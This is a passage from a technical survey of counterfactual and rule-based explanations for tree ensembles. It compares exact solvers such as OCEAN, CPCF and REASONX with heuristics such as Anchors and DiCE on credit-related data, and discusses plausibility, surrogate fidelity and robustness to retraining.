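Before they finish, CPCF and OCEAN can both return the best counterfactual found so far, with a lower bound on the optimal objective value. CPCF usually found good counterfactuals sooner. MACE and MaxSAT did not provide such intermediate results in this study.

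Changing the distance measure has little effect on CPCF. To penalise squared changes in the credit forest, we only need to replace the income penalties of 0, 5 and 15 with 0, 25 and 225, and the debt penalty of 5 with 25. Squared changes turn OCEAN's linear program into a quadratic one, and OCEAN's disadvantage was especially large on data with many numerical features.

A small decision diagram summarises the results and shows which solver to use for a given data set and ensemble. It gives the fastest method in about 88% of the cases used to build it. MACE is left out because it was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons. The diagram's accuracy could well be lower on new data sets, because no data sets were held out to test it.

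### Counterfactuals that resemble real cases

An optimal counterfactual can lie in a region with almost no training examples, where the ensemble still assigns a class but often on little evidence. Parmentier and Vidal address this with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees that detects outliers. Random splits separate an unusual case from the others in fewer steps than a typical one, so a long average path through the trees indicates a typical case.

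OCEAN and CPCF can encode these extra trees in the same way as the trees of the original forest. They train the isolation forest on cases of the desired class and require the counterfactual's average path to reach a minimum length. Khouna and colleagues correct the length for leaves where several training cases remain, because further splits would have been necessary to separate them. For a leaf with m cases, where m is more than 2, they add:

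```
2 × ln(m − 1) + 2 × 0.5772 − 2 × (m − 1)/m
```

For example, a leaf at depth 4 with ten cases counts as a path of about 7.7 steps. The minimum length is set so that 10% of the training cases count as outliers. This limit excludes unusual cases but does not set a minimum confidence for the forest's prediction, so a counterfactual can meet it with a mean score just above 0.5.

The requirement slows the search. The table gives median times in seconds for soft-voting forests. The shares of plausible counterfactuals are CPCF's results without the requirement.

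| Data set | Already plausible | CPCF, without → with | OCEAN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 4.62 → 10.92 | 10.31 → 27.00 |
| Online news | 82% | 6.28 → 21.60 | 41.88 → 132.48 |
| Spambase | 50% | 11.58 → 43.44 | 61.92 → 106.68 |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.87 → 16.51 | 7.16 → 38.02 |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.62 → 18.50 | 20.19 → 78.45 |

On the breast cancer data, 26% of OCEAN's unconstrained counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 22% of CPCF's, although both methods return optimal answers. The rates probably differ because several counterfactuals can be equally near, and the solvers may choose different ones.

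Requiring plausibility can also put a counterfactual much farther from the original input. In the 2021 experiments, it raised the average distance from 0.09 to 1.13 on German credit data and from 0.03 to 0.56 on data about credit card defaults. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a real trade-off, because a misleading target doesn't help anyone. But, as with a minimum confidence, whether there is a trade-off depends on who makes the decision. If the bank applies this forest automatically, an applicant who matches the nearer counterfactual gets the loan, however unusual that counterfactual is.

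Whether a counterfactual counts as plausible also depends heavily on the details of the test. Between the 2021 and 2026 studies, the share of unconstrained counterfactuals that were plausible rose from 0% to 70% on the credit card data and fell from 100% to 50% on Spambase. Both studies treated 10% of the training cases as outliers, but the later one corrected the path lengths, looked for counterfactuals in both directions and dropped the restrictions on age and sex. A plausibility requirement should therefore come with a description of how it works, as a distance should.

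### Computing the answers in advance

MACE, OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF start a new search for every applicant. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal instead do most of the computation once for each forest. They merge the forest's trees into one tree whose leaves are boxes, then index the boxes for each class. The nearest counterfactual is the nearest point in the nearest box with the desired class. The index and this rule together form a counterfactual map.

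In the merged credit forest, the two boxes that lead to a loan lie at distances of 10 and 15 from our applicant. The nearer one, with incomes from 40 to 50 and debts of at most 20, contains the nearest counterfactual.

A large forest can have millions of boxes, and checking them all would be slow. The index therefore uses a k-d tree, which groups neighbouring boxes inside larger ones. No box in a group can be closer to the query than the larger box around it. The search opens the closest group first and stops when every unopened group is at least as far away as the best box found so far, which guarantees that the answer is optimal. On the breast cancer data, the search visited an average of about 2,700 of the index's roughly 2.5 million nodes per query.

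The table compares this method with OCEAN on soft-voting forests of 100 trees with at most five levels. The last column, calculated from the paper's average times, shows how many counterfactuals a user must request before the map takes less time in total.

| Data set | Seconds to build the map | Seconds for 1,000 answers from the map | Seconds for 1,000 answers from OCEAN | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
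| COMPAS | 0.2 | 1.4 | 619 | 1 |
| FICO credit data | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1,273 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 467 | 32.1 | 42,983 | 11 |
| Seeds | 120 | 8.5 | 5,069 | 24 |
| Breast cancer | 557 | 45.2 | 1,143 | 505 |

A bank that explains thousands of decisions from the same forest would benefit from a map, while someone who wants one explanation may be better off with a solver. The study did not include CPCF, and including it would probably raise the number of explanations needed to make the map worthwhile. Memory can also be a limit. The index took about 1.8 gigabytes for the breast cancer data and 3.2 gigabytes for the diabetes data.

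Users can still set the penalty for changing each feature when they request an answer, including a prohibitive penalty for features that cannot change. A bound on the forest's score is harder to add later, because the boxes record only the class. In the credit forest, the box for incomes above 50 contains some points with a mean score of 0.667 and others with 0.800. To enforce a bound of 0.75, we would have to build another map that treats "mean of at least 0.75" as the desired class.

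Building the map becomes the main obstacle as forests grow. For 1,000 trees with up to ten levels on the breast cancer data, it took 6,633 seconds, while each query took about 34 milliseconds. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal therefore offer a version that stops after a set number of boxes and leaves the rest of the space unresolved. If the nearest known box with the desired class is no farther away than the nearest unresolved region, the answer is optimal. Otherwise, the answer's distance exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between those two distances. With a limit of one million boxes, building the map for the same forest took 180 seconds, and the method still proved every answer in the tests optimal.

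## How do exact methods compare with heuristic explainers?

Anchors and DiCE rely only on a model's outputs for the inputs they test, so their results can be wrong even for a model as small as the credit forest.

### How Anchors builds a rule

*MAnchors* states the problem that Anchors tries to solve roughly as follows, where τ is the precision threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the rule misses it:

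```
maximise    coverage(r)
subject to  r covers the instance  and  P( precision(r) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ
```

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on Anchors, gives two reasons for not computing its rules exactly. No program can compute a rule's exact precision for an arbitrary model, and there are too many possible rules to try them all. Anchors therefore estimates precision and, at each step, adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision.

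The early version uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide when it has enough samples to prefer one condition over another. By the same inequality, about 600 samples are enough to be 95% sure that an estimated precision is at most 0.05 too high. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 samples.

*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes two shortcuts in the standard software. The KL-LUCB algorithm selects a small group of high-precision rules to use in place of all the candidates. The software also looks for the rule with the fewest conditions rather than the largest coverage, because shorter rules tend to cover more cases. But a rule with a single condition, such as a capital gain above 7,000 dollars, covers far fewer people than many rules with two conditions.

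Suppose we use Anchors to explain why the credit forest refuses an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 25. If 96% of the samples with debts above 20 have incomes of at most 50, the rule "if debt > 20, refuse" has a precision of 0.96. If no condition on income does as well, the search stops there, since 0.96 is above a threshold of 0.95. But an applicant with an income of 60 and the same debt gets the loan. The rule meets Anchors' standard, which allows some exceptions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a debt above 20 always leads to refusal. If the samples had included more high incomes, the same search would have added a condition on income.

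Adding conditions one at a time can also make the search miss the best rule. If two conditions determine the class only when combined, neither looks useful alone, and the search may start with a less important condition that raises precision slightly.

*A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, proves that an idealised version gives meaningful explanations for simple if-then classifiers. However, this version can leave out a word that occurs too often. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains the word "great", and the sampler removes each word with probability 1/2. If "great" occurs five times, at least one copy survives in 97% of the samples. The empty rule therefore passes a threshold of 0.95, and the explanation omits "great", even though it is the only word the classifier uses.

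### How DiCE searches a forest

A forest has no useful gradients for DiCE to follow, so DiCE instead generates candidate inputs and runs the model on them.

Random sampling finds counterfactuals easily but rarely finds near ones. Our applicant has an income of 35 and a debt of 25. If a crude sampler draws incomes uniformly from 0 to 200 and debts uniformly from 0 to 100, the credit forest grants the loan to 76% of the draws. The nearest counterfactual is at an L1 distance of 10, but only one draw in 1,600 gets the loan and lies within a distance of 15 of the applicant.

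DiCE is less crude than this and often leaves several features unchanged, but it can still make larger changes than necessary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal give an example from the breast cancer data, in which each feature is a score from 1 to 10. The nearest counterfactual raises the score for "bare nuclei" from 4 to 5. DiCE raises that score to 7 and another from 4 to 5, a total change of 4 instead of 1.

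### REASONX against DiCE

State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE on 100 test instances from the Adult dataset. The model was an XGBoost ensemble, which REASONX approximated with a surrogate tree. DiCE returned between two and five counterfactuals per instance, and the comparison used only the nearest one. The distances are on REASONX's scale, where a change of category counts as 1.

| Method | Setting | Instances answered | Mean L1 distance | Mean L1 distance with race and sex fixed |
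|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2 counterfactuals | 100% | 1.036 | 0.727 |
| DiCE | 3 counterfactuals | 100% | 0.896 | 0.629 |
| DiCE | 4 counterfactuals | 100% | 0.855 | 0.593 |
| DiCE | 5 counterfactuals | 100% | 0.821 | 0.532 |
| REASONX | Depth 3 | 96% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| REASONX | Depth 4 | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| REASONX | Depth 5 | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |

A distance of 0.047 is equivalent to about $4,700 of capital gains. Many of REASONX's answers probably just move capital gains past a threshold.

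The comparison favours REASONX in several ways. REASONX minimises the same distance that the test measures. State and colleagues removed one of DiCE's disadvantages by setting its weight for variety to zero, but they left its other settings at their defaults. They also excluded the 4% of instances without an answer from REASONX's averages. This exclusion cannot explain the gap, because the mean at depth 3 would be only 0.38 even if all four missing distances were 8, the maximum possible with the data's eight features.

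The surrogate is a more serious problem. DiCE queries the XGBoost model, whereas REASONX finds the nearest point that changes the surrogate's prediction. The surrogates agreed with the XGBoost model in 92% to 95% of cases overall, but a nearest counterfactual lies on the edge of a leaf, where disagreement is more likely. The reported results don't show how many of REASONX's counterfactuals changed the XGBoost model's prediction. Any that didn't would make REASONX's average distance look too short. A user can run the XGBoost model on each counterfactual and use DiCE if the prediction doesn't change.

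DiCE's own figures are evidence that doesn't depend on the surrogate. With two counterfactuals per instance, DiCE's mean distance fell from 1.036 to 0.727 when race and sex were fixed, even though fixing them can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer. If the 100 instances were the same with and without this restriction, DiCE's unconstrained counterfactuals were on average at least 0.3 farther away than necessary.

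With race and sex fixed, DiCE took 1.0 to 1.7 seconds per instance. REASONX was faster under L1 at every depth, but slower under L∞ with a tree of depth 5.

### REASONX against Anchors

State and colleagues compared factual rules from Anchors and REASONX using the same data and the same kind of model. The bound is the minimum precision for Anchors and the minimum confidence for REASONX. The REASONX surrogate here has depth 3.

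| Method | Bound | Instances answered | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100% | 1.72 | 0.893 | 0.225 | 0.294 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| REASONX | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 0.015 |
| REASONX | 0.90 | 76% | 2.97 | 0.974 | 0.645 | 0.009 |
| REASONX | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 0.009 |

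At bounds of 0.90 and 0.95, the average precision of the Anchors rules was below the bound, so at least some of the rules did not meet it.

REASONX would still lead in coverage even if each unanswered instance counted as a rule with a coverage of 0. Its average would be about 0.49 at every bound, roughly twice the best figure for Anchors.

REASONX's lead in precision is much weaker. At a bound of 0.95, it would match Anchors over all 100 instances only if the 30 without an answer had an average precision of about 0.82. But 19 of those 30 had no answer even at a bound of 0.80, so the surrogate's rule either had a precision below 0.80 or predicted the wrong class. Over all instances, Anchors may well have been at least as precise.

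The two tools also measured the precision and coverage of their rules differently. Anchors used its own samples, while REASONX used the surrogate tree. The times exclude preparation, which for REASONX includes training the surrogate. An organisation that explains many decisions has to do this preparation only once, so REASONX is probably still faster in that setting.

Anchors' rules were shorter, especially at the two lower bounds. Some of REASONX's extra conditions may be redundant, since it returns the whole path.

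State and colleagues do not claim that REASONX outperforms tools built for a single type of explanation. Both comparisons cover one data set and one black-box model, so they are stronger evidence of how the tools differ than of which is better in general.

### How far heuristic counterfactuals are from the optimum

Comparing exact and heuristic methods is cleaner when both explain the ensemble itself. Parmentier and Vidal compared Feature Tweaking's answers with the proven optimum from OCEAN, using 20 instances per data set and forests of 100 trees.

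| Data set | Total L1 distance of Feature Tweaking's answers, as a multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Phishing | 1.4 |
| COMPAS | 4.5 |
| German credit | 4.8 |
| Credit card defaults | 10.2 |
| Adult | 15.9 |
| Online news | 31.7 |

Feature Tweaking found no valid counterfactual on two other data sets, Spambase and student performance. It was also slower than OCEAN on all six data sets in the table, taking 3 to 29 seconds per answer.

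The largest ratio may exaggerate the harm. In another experiment in the same paper, the average cost of an optimal counterfactual on the online news data was only 0.01, so even a modest error would produce a large ratio. On the Adult data the optimal cost was 0.21, so a ratio of 15.9 is more worrying.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal tested DiCE and three heuristics designed for trees, namely Feature Tweaking, LIRE and EECE. LIRE, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada proposed in 2023, considers only regions that contain training cases. EECE improves on Feature Tweaking and also considers LIRE's regions. The table gives the average distance as a multiple of the optimum for forests of 100 trees, with 1,000 queries per forest. The percentages show how often a method found no valid counterfactual. LIRE and EECE always found one.

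| Data set | Type of features | DiCE | Feature Tweaking | LIRE | EECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Categorical and binary | 1.0 (15.1%) | 1.0 (41.4%) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| FICO credit data | Categorical and binary | 1.3 (16.6%) | 1.0 (63.0%) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | Ordinal | 2.8 (2.2%) | 1.6 (93.2%) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Diabetes | Numerical | 4.4 (1.0%) | 3.2 (79.3%) | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Seeds | Numerical | 4.8 (1.0%) | 1.9 (78.5%) | 3.4 | 2.3 |

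DiCE's results vary with feature type. Categorical and binary features have few values to try, so when DiCE finds a counterfactual, it is usually close to optimal. With numerical features, DiCE almost always finds a counterfactual, but a sampled value rarely lands just past a threshold. Five data sets are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it fits the way DiCE searches. The largest average ratio in the study was 5.8, for DiCE on the diabetes data with five trees.

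The averages cover only valid counterfactuals, which makes Feature Tweaking look better than it is. Its ratio of 1.6 on the breast cancer data is based on fewer than 7% of the queries. LIRE's counterfactuals are farther away partly because they stay in regions with real cases, so one that is 2.4 times as far away as the nearest counterfactual may be more realistic.

The averages also hide differences between individuals. In the four breast cancer examples that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal give, DiCE's counterfactuals required 1.5 to 4 times as much change as necessary.

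Heuristics are often, but not always, faster than exact methods. For 1,000 breast cancer queries, DiCE took 1,951 seconds, longer than the exact method OCEAN. On the diabetes data, DiCE took 1,278 seconds and was more than 30 times as fast as OCEAN. LIRE needed less than 25 seconds on every data set, after at most 33 seconds of preparation.

### Checking heuristic rules with a solver

A solver can also test an explanation from another tool. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for LIME and Anchors on XGBoost models. They translated each model into formulas for an SMT solver, fixed the feature values in the explanation and asked whether any input with those values gets a different class. If such an input exists, the explanation doesn't guarantee the prediction. If none exists, they checked whether a smaller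 set of features would be enough.

One example uses a small model that classifies animals. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same data set meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The explanation fails because it doesn't mention the tail. The model has one tree per class, and the highest score wins. Having no tail raises the toad's "amphibian" score from −0.0547 to 0.0079, above the "reptile" score of −0.0445 for an animal that isn't venomous.

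To repair an explanation, the program runs the usual loop for finding a sufficient reason but tries to remove the features in the original explanation last. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It guarantees the class but is longer than the Anchors rule.

The main experiment used five data sets and up to 5,579 different instances from each. The models had 50 trees of depth 3 per class.

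| Data set | LIME explanations refuted | Anchors rules refuted | Features in the Anchors rule | Features in the exact reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the prediction. On the German credit data, a rule needs nine features on average to guarantee the prediction, but the Anchors rules had about two.

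The refutation rates show how often a rule has an exception, but not how common the exceptions are. An Anchors rule with a precision of 0.97 meets Anchors' precision target, but the solver still refutes it because it has exceptions. So the 80.5% for Adult is compatible with Takemura and Inoue's finding that Anchors rules for an Adult random forest had an average precision of 0.99. Some exceptions may also be combinations of values that no real person has, but others, such as the toad, are real cases.

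The test is harder to interpret for LIME, which returns weights with no guarantee that the listed features determine the prediction. The results therefore show what happens if someone reads a LIME list as such a guarantee. Ignatiev and colleagues also had to set the number of features LIME returned, and they used the number in an exact reason for the same instance. SHAP also returns weights, so the same kind of test would first have to turn them into a set of features.

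### The case for heuristics

An applicant who wants to examine a bank's decision usually cannot get the bank's model. Anchors and DiCE can work without it, but Ignatiev and colleagues' solver needs a formula for the whole model. REASONX can train a surrogate on the model's outputs, but its proofs then apply to the surrogate.

Heuristics also work on models and data that the exact methods for trees do not cover. Anchors can explain a text classifier by removing words, while State and colleagues call extending REASONX to text and images "non-trivial". Vidal and Ferry point out that heuristics can still be used when an exact solution cannot be found, and that researchers can measure their quality on smaller problems with a known optimum.

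A guarantee for every possible input may also be stronger than a person needs. If nobody with a debt above 20 earned more than 50, the rule "if debt > 20, refuse" would match the credit forest's decision for every real applicant with such a debt. An exact reason for the applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 25 would still have to include income. Some of the nine features in the German credit reasons may similarly be needed only for cases that never occur. Anchors takes the data into account through its samples, but only as well as those samples resemble real cases. An exact method can also exclude impossible inputs, but someone has to specify them.

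A good heuristic can beat an exact method that has to stop early. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal tested this on the diabetes data with 100 trees of up to ten levels, using the version of their counterfactual map that stops after a set number of boxes.

| Method | Preparation in seconds | Average distance as a multiple of the optimum | Answers proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with 10,000 boxes | 6.8 | 1.72 | 0.8% |
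| Map with 100,000 boxes | 21.2 | 1.06 | 52.8% |
| Map with 1,000,000 boxes | 32.7 | 1.00 | 100% |
| EECE | 14.7 | 1.10 | None |
| LIRE | 14.0 | 2.62 | None |

With 10,000 boxes, the map's counterfactuals were much farther away than EECE's, but each came with a limit on how far it could be from the optimum. EECE gives no such limit, so its users cannot tell which answers are close to optimal. For this forest, another 18 seconds of preparation would have given them answers proved optimal. On the FICO data with 1,000 trees, EECE was also slower, taking over two hours to prepare and 6.7 seconds per query. The complete map took 11 seconds to build and answered each query in 7 milliseconds.

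Someone with access to the model can combine exact and heuristic methods. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal suggest a system that answers most queries quickly and calls an exact solver only for the difficult ones. Ignatiev and colleagues' check of a rule from Anchors averaged at most 0.17 seconds on four of their five data sets, less time than Anchors took to produce the rule. On the German credit data, the check took 1.33 seconds, and repairing a refuted rule took about eight seconds.

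## What is guaranteed when the tree only imitates another model, or is retrained?

A solver's proof applies only to the tree the solver is given. State and colleagues distinguish three uses of that tree in REASONX, and the proof guarantees something different in each.

| Use of the tree | Where its training labels come from | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Recorded classes | The decisions people actually receive |
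| Global surrogate | Another model's predictions for the whole data set | The surrogate |
| Local surrogate | Another model's predictions for artificial cases around one instance | The surrogate, and only near that instance |

Suppose the bank decides with a neural network and the credit tree is a global surrogate for it. The 135 of 150 cases in leaf C are now those in which the network granted the loan, so the confidence of 0.90 becomes the leaf's fidelity, the estimated share of its cases in which the network's decision matches the tree's. A minimum-confidence threshold then removes leaves with low fidelity. The solver can still prove that an income of 41 changes the surrogate's prediction for our applicant, but the network may still refuse the loan.

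A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what makes the other model more accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found simple surrogates that agreed closely with a neural network but missed the accuracy it had gained over simpler models. Those were regression models, but the same problem is possible with the Adult data. XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.851, against 0.802 for a depth-3 tree trained on the recorded classes. The depth-3 surrogate disagreed with XGBoost in about 8% of cases, which is more than enough to include every case behind XGBoost's lead of 5 percentage points.

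A surrogate's rule may also name features that the imitated model doesn't need. For one high earner, the surrogate's rule required a capital gain above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5, with a fidelity of 0.994. State and colleagues conclude that XGBoost uses education here. But the fidelity shows only that XGBoost predicts a high income for nearly everyone in that leaf, which it could do from capital gains alone.

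### From a leaf to a smaller region

When a user adds constraints, the answer usually covers only part of a leaf, and the fidelity there can be very different. If a leaf has fidelity f and the smaller region contains a share s of its cases, the region's fidelity on those cases can lie anywhere between these limits:

```
lowest:   max(0, (f − 1 + s) / s)
highest:  min(1, f / s)
```

The network disagrees with the tree on 15 of leaf C's 150 cases. A region with 50 of those cases could contain all 15 disagreements, for a fidelity of 0.70, or none, for a fidelity of 1. A region with 15 cases or fewer could have any fidelity from 0 to 1. If a leaf's fidelity is exactly 1, however, every smaller region within it also has a fidelity of 1 on the cases used for the estimate.

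In 2023, State and colleagues simply assumed that the surrogate was good enough. The 2026 version of REASONX estimates the fidelity of each contrastive rule separately, provided that the user supplies the imitated model:

1. It draws 10,000 points uniformly from the region that the rule describes. The method, called Hit-and-Run, starts inside the region, picks a random direction, jumps to a random position along that line within the region, and repeats.
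2. It runs the imitated model on every point.
3. It reports the share of points that receive the desired class.

With 10,000 independent points, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of at most 0.01. Successive Hit-and-Run points are not independent, so the true margin is somewhat larger.

If the answer fixes every feature, as the nearest counterfactual under L1 does for a fully specified applicant, REASONX runs the model once and reports 1 or 0, and this result is certain for that point.

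REASONX reports "NA" (not available) unless the rule fixes all nominal and ordinal features and sets limits on all continuous ones. Uniform sampling is computationally intractable when categories or whole numbers can vary. A user can often get an estimate by fixing a category and adding sensible limits, such as an age of at most 90. Minimised answers always have fixed categories.

Uniform sampling also ignores how features occur together. One contrastive rule for the XGBoost surrogate had an estimated fidelity of 0.9982. It allowed capital gains from 0 to 4,243.5, capital losses from 0 to 1,805 and working weeks of 1 to 99 hours. In a uniform sample from this region, practically everyone has both a capital gain and a capital loss, and a 90-hour week is as common as a 40-hour week, so the estimate is a poor measure of the rule's fidelity for ordinary employees. State and colleagues considered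 sampling from a distribution fitted to real data, but this requires an extra data set, which may have few cases in the region. Where real cases are available, a user could also check the model's predictions for them.

### Five credit-related data sets

State and colleagues tested all three uses on five data sets, with 100 test instances per data set. The trees had depth 3, and the imitated model was XGBoost. For each local surrogate, they generated 10,000 artificial cases by keeping the instance's nominal and ordinal features and varying each continuous feature by up to one standard deviation. "Answered" is the share of instances with at least one contrastive rule.

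| Data set | Features fixed in local surrogates | Tree as model: accuracy / answered | Global surrogate: fidelity / answered | Local surrogate: fidelity / answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 4 of 8 | 0.802 / 82% | 0.921 / 93% | 0.946 / 100% |
| South German Credit | 17 of 20 | 0.733 / 76% | 0.767 / 77% | 0.952 / 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0 of 10 | 0.936 / 95% | 0.983 / 99% | 0.874 / 100% |
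| Credit card defaults | 3 of 11 | 0.780 / 74% | 0.921 / 92% | 0.994 / 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 8 of 14 | 0.845 / 83% | 0.905 / 90% | 0.991 / 80% |

For the global surrogates, the share of instances that get an answer is close to the fidelity, just as it is close to the accuracy when the tree itself is the model. This does not hold for the local surrogates. On South German Credit, they agree with XGBoost in 95% of cases, but more than a third of the instances get no contrastive rule.

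Suppose our applicant's neighbourhood contains only incomes from 31 to 39. The bank's model predicts refusal for all of them, so the local surrogate is a single leaf with that prediction. Its fidelity is 1, but it has no path that leads to a loan. REASONX therefore prints "No answer", although an income of 41 might be enough. A surrogate can easily match the model in any neighbourhood that lies entirely on one side of the model's decision boundary, but it cannot provide a contrastive rule there.

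This is especially likely on South German Credit, where only three features can vary. If the 35 unanswered instances all had a local fidelity of 1, the average for the other 65 would be about 0.93 instead of 0.952. The two data sets with more than half of their features fixed also have the lowest shares of answered instances.

A wider neighbourhood would cross the boundary more often, but a small tree may then imitate the model less well. On Give Me Some Credit, where all ten features vary, every instance got an answer, but the local fidelity was only 0.874. The global fidelity of 0.983 is less impressive than it looks, because about 93% of the people in that data set belong to one class. State and colleagues suggest generating neighbourhoods with a more stable method from LORE, another rule-based explainer.

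Local surrogates also gave closer counterfactuals on four of the five data sets. On the Australian data, the mean L1 distance was 0.085, against 0.733 for the global surrogate. Much of this difference probably arises because the neighbourhoods exclude changes of category, each of which adds 1 to the distance, and keep any threshold that the tree learns within one standard deviation of the instance. On Give Me Some Credit, which has no categorical features, both kinds of surrogate had a mean distance of 0.018.

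The conditions on a local surrogate's paths don't include the limits of the neighbourhood. A leaf with income > 38 also covers an income of 500, where the tree had no training cases. Users should therefore add these limits as constraints. The answer also assumes that all nominal and ordinal features are immutable.

### One query over two trees

A bank may retrain its model while an applicant is still working towards a counterfactual. If the bank has both the old and the new tree, REASONX can search for counterfactuals that work in both:

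```
sat(cross(inst(F,  old, refuse, 0), inst(F,  new, refuse, 0),
          inst(CE, old, grant,  0), inst(CE, new, grant,  0),
          {F.income = 35, F.debt = 25}))
```

Each answer for CE is the overlap between a leaf of the old tree and a leaf of the new one. If retraining moved the top split from an income of 40 to 42, the nearest counterfactual valid in both trees would be at a distance of 7 instead of 5. The nearest counterfactual valid in both trees can never be closer than the nearest one in either tree alone, because a counterfactual that works in both trees also works in each.

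State and colleagues simulated retraining by splitting the Adult data into two halves and training a tree of depth 3 on each. They explained the prediction that a 61-year-old earns at most $50,000. Race, sex and type of employer had to stay the same, and age and education could not fall.

| | First tree | Second tree | Both trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band of capital gains | 5,095.5 to 5,316.5 | 5,119 to 5,316.5 | 5,119 to 5,316.5 |
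| Upper band of capital gains | above 7,055.5 | above 7,073.5 | above 7,073.5 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 5,095.51 | 5,119.01 | 5,119.01 |

Capital gains between 5,095.5 and 5,119 and between 7,055.5 and 7,073.5 no longer work after the change. The thresholds moved by only about 24 and 18 dollars, but the first tree's best answer in each band lies just past the old threshold, so it no longer works. A slightly larger capital gain would have avoided the problem, and would have raised the normalised distance only from 0.0510 to 0.0512.

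Adding trees quickly increases the computation the query needs. With four leaves per class, the query above has 4⁴ = 256 combinations of paths, and a third tree raises the number to 4,096. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) instead encodes all the trees in one mixed-integer program. The method looks for a change, within a cost limit, that maximizes the lowest score across the models. In each round, the solver finds the best change for a weighted combination of the models, and the method then gives more weight to the models that score this change lowest. For trees, it returns the best change from all rounds, and the solver's bounds limit how far this can be from the optimum. But there may be no change within the cost limit that is approved under every model, or the models may have no approved region in common.

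### Models that do not exist yet

Both methods need the competing models in advance. State and colleagues say that REASONX gives no guarantee for future models it has not received. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that no counterfactual method can give such a guarantee without assumptions about how the model changes. For every tree ensemble, another exists that invalidates all of its counterfactuals on a given data set. They add that a lender may not want old advice to remain valid after a drastic model change, such as one following an economic crisis.

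Retraining can invalidate counterfactuals even when the data barely changes. When Dutta and colleagues removed one case from the German credit data and retrained an XGBoost model, only 73% of the counterfactuals from Feature Tweaking remained valid. Their remedy, RobX, runs the model on 1,000 random points around a counterfactual and subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. If the result is below a chosen limit, RobX moves the counterfactual towards nearby training cases that pass the same test.

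They also tried a simpler remedy, requiring a higher score from the original model. The table shows results on FICO credit data, where they trained one model on half of the training data and new models on the other half. The counterfactuals come from FOCUS, a heuristic that approximates trees with smooth functions.

| Method | Still valid after retraining | Mean L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 29.5% | 0.21 |
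| Score above 0.7 | 92.2% | 0.59 |
| Score above 0.75 | 98.9% | 1.13 |
| Score above 0.8 | 100% | 2.11 |
| Score above 0.5, then RobX | 100% | 1.52 |

A bound on the ensemble's score can therefore protect against retraining as well as uncertain predictions. A bound of 0.75 achieved nearly the same validity as RobX at a smaller distance, but its counterfactuals looked much less like real cases. The paper calls RobX's extra distance slight, although here it is about six times the original distance.

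For random forests, the required bound follows from a short calculation. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, retrained forests on the same data, so only the random choices in training changed. At a given point, each new tree votes for a loan with some probability p, independently of the others, so the number of votes among N trees follows a binomial distribution. If p is exactly 1/2 and N is odd, a new forest grants the loan half the time, however many trees it has. For a new forest of 101 trees to grant the loan with 90% probability, p must be about 0.56, and for 99% about 0.61.

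The original forest's share of votes serves as an estimate of p, so an exact solver only needs a higher minimum for that share. The credit forest's three trees are far too few for a good estimate, but they show the effect. A 90% chance requires p to be about 0.80, so all three trees must vote for the loan. The nearest point where they do is at a distance of 20, compared with 10 for a majority of two votes.

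In tests on eight data sets with forests of 100 trees, the optimal counterfactuals without this bound survived retraining in 17% to 92% of cases, and in fewer than half on five of the eight. The higher bound made them robust on every data set except Spambase, usually with little extra distance. Spambase needed a further margin for the error in estimating p. Forel and colleagues prove that the method finds the best robust counterfactual as the forest grows, but the only forests their proof covers are those whose trees have a single split. The calculation doesn't apply to boosted ensembles such as XGBoost, whose trees depend on one another.

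RobX did not give robust counterfactuals in their test on Spambase. By contrast, in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found that at least 99.4% of RobX's counterfactuals stayed valid after each of eight kinds of change to neural networks. On one data set in the same study, a method with a guarantee for small parameter changes kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid under such changes, but only 11% when the network was retrained from a new random start. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the type of model and the kind of change.

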